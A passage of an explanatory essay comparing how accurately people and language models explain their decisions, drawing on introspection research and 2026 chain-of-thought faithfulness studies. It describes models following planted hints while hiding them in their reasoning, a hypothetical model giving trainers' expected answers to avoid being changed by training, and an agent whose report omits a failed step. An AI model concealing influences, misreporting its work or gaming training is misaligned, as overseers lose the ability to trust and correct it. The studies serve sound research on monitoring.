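The second row matters because about half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute and could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. That is much easier than describing how they weighed nine attributes. Among people who weighed several, the correlations were slightly lower but still high. People's reports of the method they used to decide were much less accurate. These reports were still far more accurate than guessing, but more than half of the participants in every study got at least one shortcut wrong. Individual accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance, and neither reasoning ability nor people's own ratings of their insight reliably predicted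 it.

Comparing the choosers with the observers is the test that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices, tried to work out the weights and shortcuts behind them, and earned a bonus for accuracy. The choosers earned no bonus and were still more accurate. This test was harder for the choosers than the one in 1977, when outsiders saw only brief descriptions and still did as well as the people they were predicting.

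The choosers might have had other advantages, such as knowing from past experience that they hate small homes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole difference, though they accept that they have not ruled it out. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the chooser in traits such as age and background. For a refused loan applicant, an accurate report is equally useful whether the officer looked inward or relied on general self-knowledge.

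Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists predicted a much lower average correlation for the homes, 0.44, and senior academics predicted 0.32. Only three of the 147 predicted a figure as high as 0.80. But the group's prediction that 36 percent of people would report all the shortcuts correctly was almost exactly right.

The setting probably helped participants explain their choices accurately. Few real choices come as a table with nine labelled rows, and an influence may be harder to notice when it isn't written down. The participants also made 100 similar choices in a row and described them immediately. The fitted weights are estimates from a model based on the assumptions that people kept the same weights throughout and that attributes did not interact. Morris and colleagues argue that errors in the model would mostly make people look less accurate than they were.

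### Stockbrokers, burglars and magistrates

Decades ago, researchers began testing whether professionals who make similar decisions for years, often from standard files, know how they weigh the facts. They asked clinical psychologists to make diagnoses from sets of test scores, or stockbrokers to assess companies from sets of figures, then compared the weights the professionals reported with weights fitted to their judgements. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1971 review of this work that found serious discrepancies in every study that allowed a comparison. But they were struck that almost all the studies also found at least some agreement.

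They attributed the agreement to training. A stockbroker learns which figures ought to matter and can recite them without remembering any particular judgement. To show insight, brokers would have to describe the weights they give those figures more accurately than they could describe a colleague's. This explanation is less convincing now than it was in 1977, because in the studies of homes and films, untrained people described their own weights more accurately than informed observers did. It still applies to professionals, who can recite an official list of good reasons.

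*Simply criminal* fitted a model to each burglar's judgements of whether houses were occupied. The most important cue in the models was whether there was a vehicle at the house, which was also the best guide to whether anyone was home. Most burglars correctly named the most important cue in their own model. Their answers to an open question matched the models better than their ratings of the cues did, perhaps because people who rate a list of cues tend to give some credit to every one.

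Bail decisions are closer to the decisions that automated systems now make about people. Dhami (2001), in *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way*, studied how English magistrates decide whether to release defendants or keep them in custody while a case is adjourned. *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making*, a 2003 article from the same research, compares two models of these decisions in two London courts. In both courts, a simple rule of thumb predicted the decisions better than a model that weighed and combined all the relevant information, as due process requires. The magistrates relied on earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, a practice Dhami calls "passing the buck".

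A model can predict a decision well without describing how the person made it. But if the magistrates had studied each case and simply reached the same conclusion as the prosecution, the earlier decisions should have followed the facts of the cases, and Dhami found no significant relationship between the two. So if a magistrate said bail was refused because the charge was serious, that explanation would often be doubtful. The court data show what influenced the magistrates but not whether they were aware of it, and some may have known they were following the prosecution.

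A mismatch between stated and fitted weights can also be the researcher's error. Suppose a loan officer scores applicants exactly by the loan rule and truthfully says that a job counts for more than savings. A researcher who sees only the decisions will find that the officer approves people with both and refuses everyone else. If the four combinations of job and savings are equally common among applicants, the two fitted weights will be equal, and the officer's statement will look false.

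### What a loan officer or judge can be expected to know

Most of these results are compatible, because the experiments ask people about different things. Shoppers didn't consider whether a pair of stockings' position had influenced them, and didn't believe it when an interviewer suggested it, because position is no reason to think stockings are well made. Participants choosing a home to rent saw its size, a relevant reason for choosing it, in a labelled row. Nobody asked them whether they also tended to favour the home on the left. A person could describe the weights they gave to size and traffic almost perfectly and still be unaware of such a habit.

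Nisbett and Wilson predicted much of this pattern in 1977. They expected people to be accurate when an influence is noticeable and seems a likely cause, and inaccurate otherwise. They also expected outsiders to do about as well in general, but thought people would sometimes have an advantage from private knowledge, such as what they had been paying attention to. If the results for homes and films hold up outside the laboratory, people may have an advantage over outsiders more often than Nisbett and Wilson suggested.

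A loan officer who works from a form listing income, savings, employment and debts is in a similar position to the people choosing homes. If the officer says that steady employment usually counts most, the applicant has fairly good grounds to believe it. But that describes the officer's general policy, and the applicant wants to know about one refusal. Morris and colleagues measured how people weighed attributes over 100 choices, not whether they could say what determined a particular choice. An officer who gets the general weights roughly right may still be wrong about which factor decided a borderline case. Finding out what would have changed the decision is harder with a person than with a model, because an officer shown the same file with one fact changed will probably remember the first answer.

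The applicant can infer much less from an influence the officer doesn't mention. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to overlook, as influences on their judgment, the order in which they see things, the contrast with whatever came just before, and other people's posture and tone of voice. An ordinary application might look poor to an officer who has just read an excellent one, and the officer would be unlikely to mention that in the letter.

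Even when people mention such an influence, they can get cause and effect the wrong way round. In another of the 1977 experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm and enthusiastic in one version and cold and intolerant in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, appearance and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them like him less. But the accent was essentially the same in both versions, and most people who saw the warm one found it attractive, so it was disliking the teacher that had made his accent seem irritating. A loan officer could similarly blame an applicant's "poor presentation", quite honestly, for a bad impression that had some other source.

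Judges have a further difficulty, because their training supplies legally acceptable reasons that sound right whether or not they influenced the judge. These reasons can still justify the ruling, and an appeal court can check whether they support it without knowing what caused it. Judges probably identify the cause less reliably when they explain a ruling later. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped with time, as people forget details of the situation and fill the gaps with factors that usually matter.

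Someone who wants to know whether accents affect lending would therefore learn little by asking loan officers. A better test would be to have applicants with different accents present the same finances to many officers, then compare the approval rates. This could reveal an influence that no officer knew about, though it would not show which refused applicants would have got the loan with a different accent.

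## How accurately language models explain their own answers

A language model is easier to test for such a bias than a loan officer is, because the model won't remember an earlier version of the same application. The model will also explain any decision in fluent English, and if those explanations were accurate, people wouldn't need to test it.

Three kinds of text can be taken as a model's explanation of itself. Suppose a lender gives a chatbot the loan rule and an application. The model may write out its working, which researchers call a chain of thought, before it answers. For example, it may write that the applicant has no job and no savings and so scores 50 points, which is below 70. It may instead answer at once and give reasons only when the lender asks. Or the lender may ask about the model itself, such as how heavily it weighs savings.

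A model writes one word or word fragment at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of the input for the next. Reasoning written before the answer can therefore help cause it. An explanation written afterwards cannot have caused the answer, so it is accurate only if the model can recover what did. Checking a model's report about weights or internal states requires comparing it with many decisions or with measurements inside the network.

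All three can sound right without being faithful, because models learn to explain largely by imitating explanations that people wrote. People mention savings and steady work when they write about refused loans, so a model is likely to write "you have no savings" regardless of why it refused. If Nisbett and Wilson were right, many of the human explanations were themselves confabulated. Later training usually rewards correct answers or text that raters like, and neither reward depends on whether an explanation matches the computation behind it. As one would expect from this training, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the schoolbook method when explaining how it added 36 and 59.

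### Planting a hint

Researchers test chains of thought much as psychologists tested shoppers, by planting an influence. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used this procedure:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong answer.
3. Keep the case only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

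The result is a disclosure rate:

disclosure rate = (switched answers whose working acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position on new questions. They justified these answers on the merits and never mentioned the pattern. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on one suite of tasks. In 2025 Chen and colleagues ran a similar test, adding hints to questions given to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

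Young extended the test to 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 exam questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of those cases. The lowest rate for a single model was 39.7 percent (Seed-1.6-Flash) and the highest 89.9 percent (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale), and size explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered as well:

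| What the hint told the model | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

(The sixth hint moved the wrong answer to position A. It changed too few answers to give a useful rate.)

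DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent here, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed in the meantime, and that the judge, another language model, counted more responses as acknowledgements. Judging the same transcripts in a different way raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. A figure such as 25 percent therefore depends on the model, the hints and the judge, and is not the share of a model's explanations that are false.

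Most people never read the chain of thought. When Young searched for words connected with the hints, they appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Keyword counts are crude, but a gap this large means a customer who sees only the answer learns much less than a researcher who can read the chain of thought.

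### Hints in 2026 models

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) tested eleven models in October, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers put a wrong answer, as a hint, in a data field next to each science question. They used only questions that the model could usually answer correctly by itself, so that it had less reason to rely on the hint. They then measured how often the model gave the hinted answer without mentioning the field, and subtracted how often it gave the same answer with no hint. The difference was positive for every model. It was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and one other model, and 38 points for GPT-5.5.

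Gemini 3 Flash followed the most hints but was average at disclosing them. GPT-5.5 disclosed the fewest, although it followed only a moderate number.

Dhoot and colleagues also tested versions of one open model, OLMo 3, saved at successive stages of training. After training to imitate worked examples, the model followed 19 percent of hints and concealed 43 percent of the ones it followed. It often wrote that its own calculation gave C but that it would go with the B in the metadata. After the next stage, which trained it on pairs of better and worse responses, it followed fewer hints (15 percent) but concealed a larger share of them (57 percent), typically by reworking the problem until it reached the hinted answer and presenting the result as its own. This is one model family, but it shows that training can make a model less open about the hints it follows even while reducing how often it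 follows them.

Real influences rarely come as a labelled answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. They included signs of what the user would like to hear, either in the user's message or in something the model retrieved with a tool, such as a mailbox. Some signs stated the preference outright, and others were raw emails or browsing history from which the model had to infer it.

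Mentioning the preference was not enough to pass. The chain of thought had to record the decision to tailor the answer to it. The main measure is

unrecorded following = F × (1 − R)

where F is the share of answers that side with the user's preference and R is the share of those whose working records the decision. In all 15 models, unrecorded following was higher when the preference came through a tool, by between 3 and 21 percentage points. Preferences that the model had to infer generally produced more of it too.

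Gema and colleagues then told the models to name the source of everything that shaped an answer. This narrowed the gap between tool and message in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about preferences in the message. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning made no consistent difference.

This result is more worrying than the one about exam hints for a lender whose chatbot reads an applicant's correspondence before assessing the file. The influence comes from a document that nobody labelled as a hint, and the chatbot's written reasoning is least likely to include an influence of that kind.

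### When the model needs the written steps

A model can easily follow a hint like "the answer is C" without writing about it. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that when following a hint takes a calculation the model can't do without writing it down, the calculation has to appear in the chain of thought, where a reader can see it. Their evidence came only from Google's Gemini models.

Dhoot and colleagues tested the argument with hints written as small puzzles. One gave the answer as (X + D) mod 4, with letters numbered from A = 0, which works out to (23 + 3) mod 4 = 2, or C. For most models, the rate of following a hint without saying so fell to about what would be expected with no hint, and GPT-5.5's excess over that baseline dropped from 38 points to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but almost always showed that it was doing so. The experiment doesn't show whether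 the other models couldn't solve the puzzles silently or were just less inclined to use a hint they had to work out.

The protection also depends on how hard the task is for the model. Most of the eleven models needed written steps to multiply large numbers, but writing them out raised Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points. A model's successor may therefore not need written steps for the same task.

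Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a September study, approached the question from the other end. Instead of adding a hint to the question, they damaged the working. They took correct answers with at least three written steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the answer depends on the written steps, the error should carry through to it. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, over 21,238 continuations:

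| Questions | Accuracy before any change | Altered step led to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic problems (GSM8K) | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Difficult reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The harder the questions were for the model, the more its answers depended on the written steps. But the researchers had altered numbers in the arithmetic problems and statements in the other two sets, so the kind of change could have caused the difference. To test this, they put false statements in the arithmetic problems and wrong numbers in hard multistep arithmetic. The false statements carried through to the answer only 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 64.5 percent for the wrong numbers. Difficulty accounted for nearly all the variation that their statistical model could explain.

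Jia and Mu's conclusion that the model ignores its own reasoning on easy tasks is a little too strong. Suppose a model scoring an applicant with both a job and savings writes down 50, 15, 5 and 20, and a researcher changes the total from 90 to 60. If the model still approves the loan, it may have added up the earlier lines again, in which case it used all of its reasoning except the altered line. The researchers also couldn't reliably separate cases where a model ignored the error from cases where it noticed and corrected it. Ignored errors made up from 4 to 89 percent of the recoveries, depending on the instructions to the judge.

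On hard tasks, a mistake in a model's written reasoning can reach the answer before anyone can intervene, which may be a problem for monitoring. But it helps someone who wants an explanation afterwards, because they can find the mistake in the reasoning.

### Which steps mattered

Even if the working as a whole affects the answer, a reader still has to find the steps that mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, also from September, measured this without altering anything. They restarted the model 50 times from each point in its working and counted how often it reached the same final answer. The importance of a step is

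importance = P(same answer, restarting after the step) − P(same answer, restarting before it)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote two remarks that look equally important on the page but had different effects. It first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again, which changed nothing. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. It found a wrong sign there, and the probability of reaching its final answer rose from about 52 to 94 percent.

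Du and colleagues tested small Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics problems. Few steps clearly moved the probability by more than 10 points. When other language models tried to identify these steps by reading the working, capable ones beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score possible given the measurement noise. Training a model for this task helped a lot when the final answer was wrong and much less when it was right.

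An answer may still depend on a step with a low score. If a model scoring the approved applicant would add the joint 20 points every time it restarted, writing that line barely changes the probability of approval. Without those points, though, the applicant would only just reach 70. The measure shows where the outcome was still open, so it is more useful for finding how an answer could have gone differently than for listing everything the answer depended on.

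### Whether a chain of thought counts as an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, set four conditions for a faithful chain:

- **Causal relevance:** changing a step would change the conclusion.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion comes from the written reasoning and not from some other source.
- **Completeness:** the chain discloses all the critical causes.
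- **Soundness:** the reasoning follows proper standards, such as logic.

They then show how chains of thought break these conditions. A model may take its answer from a hint and then write reasoning to justify it. It may write that a triangle's longest side is 16 and a few lines later use the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction, so a reader who followed the written steps would not reach the model's answer. It may also use a memorised shortcut but describe a longer method.

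Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that 217 relied on it as an account of the model's reasoning, either in their method or in an argument that a system was safe. In medical AI, 14 of 35 papers did. Barez and colleagues want researchers to test chains of thought and report the tests, rather than treat a chain as sufficient evidence of the model's reasoning. They still think chains are worth reading for communication and monitoring.

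Soundness fits awkwardly in this list, and the argument is stronger without it. Suppose a model adds 50 and 15 to get 75, writes that down, and approves the loan because 75 is above 70. Its explanation accurately reports bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues concede that soundness is not strictly required, since a model can reason incorrectly, but they then call the four conditions jointly necessary.

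In the best reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because any short text must leave out most of a network's computation. They collected chains that failed the hint test from three small open models, where at least 80 percent failed in every setting, and applied other tests to them. In many settings, replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases, and the highest figure was 60 percent. For some models, more than half of the chains they could check contained a step that changed the answer when the model was trained to forget it. They also found that a hint can influence the answer partly through a chain that never mentions it.

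They then let each model try many times, reasoning that if the mention of a hint had merely been squeezed out, it should turn up in some of the attempts. With n attempts that follow the hint, of which c mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen attempts mentions it is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With the Stanford professor hint, one model reached almost 90 percent at 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50. With hints in metadata or in marked options, extra attempts hardly helped.

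These percentages overstate how often a person who asks a question once would see the model mention the hint. If a model mentioned the hint in just 13 percent of its attempts on every question, at least one of 16 attempts would mention it 89 percent of the time.

The reply shows that failing to mention a hint doesn't make the rest of a chain worthless. How much the omission matters depends on what the reader wants to know. If a lender's model refuses people from a certain postcode and mentions only their savings, the savings may have played a part, but the applicants don't learn the fact they would most want to contest. Some chains also contain false statements about how the model reached its answer. Barez and colleagues cite a trigonometry problem given to Claude with the hint that the answer was 4. Claude's working presented a cosine of 0.8 as if it had calculated it, but tracing inside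 the network showed that it had worked backwards from the 4 to find a value that would fit. A longer explanation of the same kind would not correct this.

### Teaching a model preferences and asking about them

Hint tests show whether a model reports one influence. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) asked models for a number showing how heavily they had weighed each of several attributes, much as Morris and colleagues had asked people choosing homes. The researchers invented 100 characters with random preferences so that a model couldn't get the numbers right by common sense. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat, and each of five attributes, such as ceiling height, had a random weight between −100 and 100, so he was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

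The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller version on 50 choices by each character, without showing them the weights. The weights that best fitted the models' new choices correlated strongly with the intended ones (0.84 and 0.87). In separate conversations, where the models could not see their earlier choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighing each attribute.

| Correlation of reported weights with the weights the model used | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
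|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |

During the practice, the researchers showed the models the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half. The models' reports about preferences they had before the experiment also became more accurate.

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for less than a third of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means they accounted for a little over half. Both are well above guessing and would be a useful start for a lender's chatbot. But like the figures for people, these correlations measure how well the reports describe a general policy, not how well they explain a single refusal.

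The source of the reports is also unclear. In learning to choose flats with low ceilings for Macbeth, the model might separately have learned to write that Macbeth likes low ceilings. The statement would be true, but it would not come from the process that makes the choices, so it might stay the same if the choices later changed.

### The dispute over introspection

Several groups now disagree about whether a model has access to its own workings that an outside observer lacks. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, set two conditions for introspection. The model's report must depend on its internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, which they call privileged access. The model must also represent those states as its own, not merely be affected by them. For comparison, they describe a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever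 a certain number gets too large. The program may be right every time without monitoring itself in any interesting sense.

Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments that seemed to show introspection. In one, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did as well or better, so the models may have been picking up regularities in the sentences. When Singh and colleagues made labels unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always guessing the more common label.

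In another experiment, Anthropic researchers added the pattern for a concept to Claude's activations, and Claude sometimes detected the change. Singh and colleagues tried this on four open models and added a condition in which only the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The models often reported that someone had tampered with their activations when nobody had. They seem to detect that something is odd without identifying the source.

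In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) asked eight open models whether someone had altered their computation, and their answers were no more accurate than chance. A simple classifier reading the activations of two of the models was right 96 and 75 percent of the time, so the information was available inside those models. A model that Ferrara trained for the task became almost perfect at it.

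That last result suggests how both sides can be right. Singh and colleagues left out models trained to report on themselves because such training may create a special mechanism. The favourable evidence comes from models that had extra training.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the Macbeth experiment with an open model, Qwen3-32B, and saved it at different points in training. At an early point, its choices followed the preferences well (a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights), but its reports matched its choices poorly (0.25). After more training on choices alone, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83. They then compared which of the trained parts contributed to choosing and which to reporting. On a scale where 1 would mean identical contributions, the overlap in 32 pairs of models averaged 0.34 in those with accurate reports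 and 0.08 in the others. Accurate reports seem to come partly from the same parts of the model that make the choices.

This answers the worry about Macbeth better than any correlation between reports and choices could. But all 32 accurate models came from one saved version and all 32 inaccurate ones from another, so something else about those two versions might explain the difference. The smaller Qwen3 models never learned to report accurately under ordinary training.

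Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained models to say whether their answer would change if a hint were removed. The correct answers for training came from the models before this training. Training shifted the models' behaviour slightly, so some of those answers were no longer true of the trained models. On those questions, the models' explanations matched their current behaviour rather than the taught answers 79 percent of the time for exam hints, 82 percent for moral judgements of Reddit posts and 63 percent for refusals of requests. Models that had only memorised the taught answers would have favoured them instead, as happened when the researchers left out a part of the training that kept the models' behaviour close to the original.

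This is the best evidence so far that a model's explanation can track its behaviour. It may not satisfy the second condition of Singh and colleagues, since the model could be running through the question with and without the hint and comparing the results. A refused applicant doesn't need a report that meets that condition, only one that would have been different if the reason had been different and that is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

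Rerunning the model is still the better way to test a suspected cause, so a trained self-report would be most useful for suggesting causes nobody had thought to test.

### What the working and the final report leave open

A chain of thought can mention an influence and still leave its effect on the answer unclear. For example, a model in training might write that it could give the answer its trainers seem to expect, instead of the one it believes is right, because training would then be less likely to change it. The model might then reject this idea but still give the expected answer.

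The working shows that the model had formulated this consideration before it answered, but not that the consideration decided the answer. The dismissal may have been empty, or the model may have given the expected answer for some unrelated reason, such as a habit from earlier training. The chain would count as candid under a test that requires only a mention of the influence, but not under the stricter measure used by Gema and colleagues, because it contains no decision to act on that influence. Restarting the model many times from just before and just after the passage would show whether writing it made the expected answer more likely. If it made no difference, the consideration could still have influenced the model before the model put it into words.

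A report that a model writes after finishing a task can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose the applicant's sister has savings at another bank, but the lender's agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can't open her bank statement. The agent scores her at 65 and writes that the lender refused her because her file shows no savings, without mentioning the statement.

Every sentence of that report may be correct, but it leaves out the reason for the score. The omission alone doesn't show whether the model was hiding the problem, had lost track of it, or was imitating the many human summaries that mention only what went well. If the model mentions such failures when told to, inability is probably not the main cause of the omission.

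The sister would look for a fault in her finances, but the actual fault was that the file failed to open, and only the agent's activity log shows that.

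## Whether machines should have to explain themselves better than people do

In 2017 Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, questioned the value of making AI explain itself, because people don't explain themselves well either. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he told an audience in Sydney that "when you ask a human you're not really getting at the decision process". He said people decide first and then produce an explanation that may not be true. He thought machine learning might end up working the same way, with one system trained to give answers and another to explain them. The experiments partly support him, since people and language models both sometimes leave out an influence that changed their answer.

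His remark suggests an argument against asking more of machines than of people:

1. People accept decisions from other people whose explanations are unreliable.
2. Developers can make automated systems at least as explicable as people are.
3. Deciders that are alike in the relevant respects should meet the same standard.

It follows that automated systems need not meet a higher standard than people.

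Norvig's own conclusion was milder. He wanted explanations, but also checks on many decisions at once, where a bias would show. He imagined applying for a loan and being told he was turned down for lack of collateral. That might be the true reason, or the lender might dislike his skin colour, and he couldn't tell which from the explanation alone.

### Reasons of the kind people give one another

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) give a widely cited version of the argument in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. They support a right to an explanation and dispute only what the explanation should contain. One of their targets is a 2018 House of Lords committee report, which opposed using AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee accepted that this might delay the use of neural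 networks. Zerilli and colleagues point out that nobody expects judges to describe what happened in their brains.

Zerilli and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three levels for explaining behaviour: physics, design, and the beliefs and desires that would make sense of it. If Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, her friends want to hear that she overspent last week and is saving for a house. A complete description of her neurons would not help them. Zerilli and colleagues argue that official decisions have the same form as Mary's, so machines that take over such decisions should also give reasons at the level of beliefs and desires.

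Their examples come from car insurance. An insurer could tell a driver which factors raised or lowered the predicted risk, how many similar drivers qualified for the cheapest rate, or what happened to a similar past customer. It could also say what would have secured the cheapest rate, such as doing no more than 10 percent of their driving at night. They think the list of factors and the what-if statement come closest to human reasons.

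Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations resemble the reasons people give, which can hide their faults. For example, a feature attribution may list night driving among the factors behind a car insurance premium without showing whether driving less at night would lower it.

### How far people accept unexplained human decisions

Zerilli and colleagues give examples of human decisions that are poorly explained. They quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a loan for a well-groomed young person than for someone unshaven, though a refusal letter would not mention grooming. Judges have wide discretion, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was credible.

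Institutions rarely rely only on a decision-maker's own explanation. A bank keeps a file on the decision, a supervisor may read it, and courts publish written reasons that a higher court can examine. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) discusses the philosopher Maclure's argument that social and legal checks of this kind may make up for the limits of individual minds.

Zerilli and colleagues reply that these checks are weaker than they look. Litigants often need permission to appeal, and adding people to a decision doesn't guarantee better reasons. In a 1978 experiment, people were more willing to let someone push into a photocopier queue if the person gave a reason, even an empty one such as having to make copies. Zerilli and colleagues also object to comparing a single machine with a whole committee. That objection seems fair if the machine joins the committee. But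 if a lender replaces an officer, a supervisor and an appeals panel with a model and a form letter, the fair comparison is between the old procedure and the new one.

People may also accept human decisions because they overestimate how well they understand them. *The Human Black-Box*, by Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, reports three online experiments with about 400 people each. Some participants rated, from 1 to 7, how well they understood the way a judge predicts reoffending, a recruiter assesses video interviews, or a radiologist reads scans. Others rated their understanding of an algorithm doing the same job. Half the participants in each experiment had to explain the process in detail before rating their understanding.

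| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm predicting reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm assessing interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm reading scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Having to explain lowered the ratings of both, but those of the humans fell much more. The judge's lead over the algorithm shrank from 1.39 points to 0.19. The recruiter kept a lead of 0.80, so participants may really have understood recruiters somewhat better, or one attempt at an explanation may not have been enough to remove the illusion.

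Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make a decision themselves and assume that others make it the same way. In another experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that people find it very hard. Among those told it was easy, trying to explain the decision process lowered their rated understanding of the judge by 1.38 points, compared with 0.72 for the algorithm. Among those told it was hard, rated understanding of the judge fell by only 0.48 points. A further experiment asked some participants to describe how they differed from a radiologist before they rated their understanding. This reduced the fall for the radiologist from 1.06 points to 0.36.

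These ratings measure how well people feel they understand a decision-maker. The experiments didn't test whether participants could predict what a judge would do, and someone might predict well without being able to describe the process. Still, if people tolerate unexplained rulings partly because of an illusion of understanding, their tolerance is a poor guide to what anybody should have to explain. Treating people and machines alike could mean asking less of machines or asking more of judges and loan officers.

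### Reasons that affect later decisions

Peters argues that the comparison with machines overlooks an advantage of human explanations. People often give reasons that did not cause their decisions, but giving a reason commits them to acting on it afterwards. Suppose a recruiter rejects a candidate and cites a lack of relevant experience. If the recruiter then hires someone equally inexperienced, colleagues will complain, so the recruiter has a motive to start considering experience. The stated reason therefore helps people predict later decisions, even if it had nothing to do with the first rejection.

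Peters cites follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. People who had explained their supposed preference for a swapped photograph tended to pick that face when they chose again. In a study of political opinions, some people accepted a false account of their own answers, and the change was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for it.

A tool such as LIME describes a model without changing it. Peters imagines a system that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, while its explanation cites age, which is correlated with ethnicity in the records. The explanation will stay wrong until a programmer notices, whereas an official who cited age would tend to start using age in later decisions. Peters adds that people may trust a machine's reasons too much because they assume, from experience with people, that whoever gives a reason will go on to act on it.

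This difference is real, but it does little for a candidate the recruiter has already rejected, who still has a false account of what happened. The follow-up experiments are also slightly alarming as evidence, since the participants were sticking to choices they had never made. An official who adopts a bad reason and sticks to it becomes more predictable but no fairer. Peters notes that people are seldom accused of inconsistency, and infers that they usually live up to the reasons they give. But a refused loan applicant sees only one decision, so could not notice an inconsistency. Peters knew of no study that had compared how well human and machine explanations predict later decisions.

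Could developers give machines the same habit? Peters thought that forcing a black box to follow its explanation would defeat the purpose of using it, because the simple explanation could then do the whole job and the extra accuracy would be lost. Language models allow a less drastic approach, since the same model can both decide and explain. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, asked a model in one conversation to state a rule, such as how it handles requests that encourage discrimination. In a separate conversation, where it could not see the rule, the model answered a request of that kind. Training then maximises

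average of φ(stated rule, behaviour)

where φ is a score for how well the two agree. Researchers can keep the behaviour fixed and adjust the rules, or keep the rules fixed and adjust the behaviour.

Both directions worked on safety-related requests. Adjusting the rules raised another model's success at predicting refusals from 36 to 92 percent. Adjusting the behaviour cut the failure rate on a standard test of harmful requests from 15 to 0.5 percent, without making the model refuse many more harmless ones. Pres and colleagues also taught a model to imitate biased coins, some of which it knew only from sequences of heads and tails. For coins left out of the consistency training, the match between the biases it reported and the flips it produced rose from an R² of 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match.

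Adjusting behaviour to fit a stated rule is the feedback that Peters found missing, but the developer has to make that adjustment during training. When a lender's model gives an applicant a reason, its parameters stay the same, and it has no record of that reason in later conversations unless the lender supplies one.

The scoring also rewards agreement rather than accuracy about causes. A model that relies on ethnicity but cites age would score well wherever the two are closely correlated. Finding out which one the model relies on requires cases in which only one of them changes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method along these lines. It runs a model on an original and an altered input, and rewards reasoning that lets another model predict the first model's answer to the altered input.

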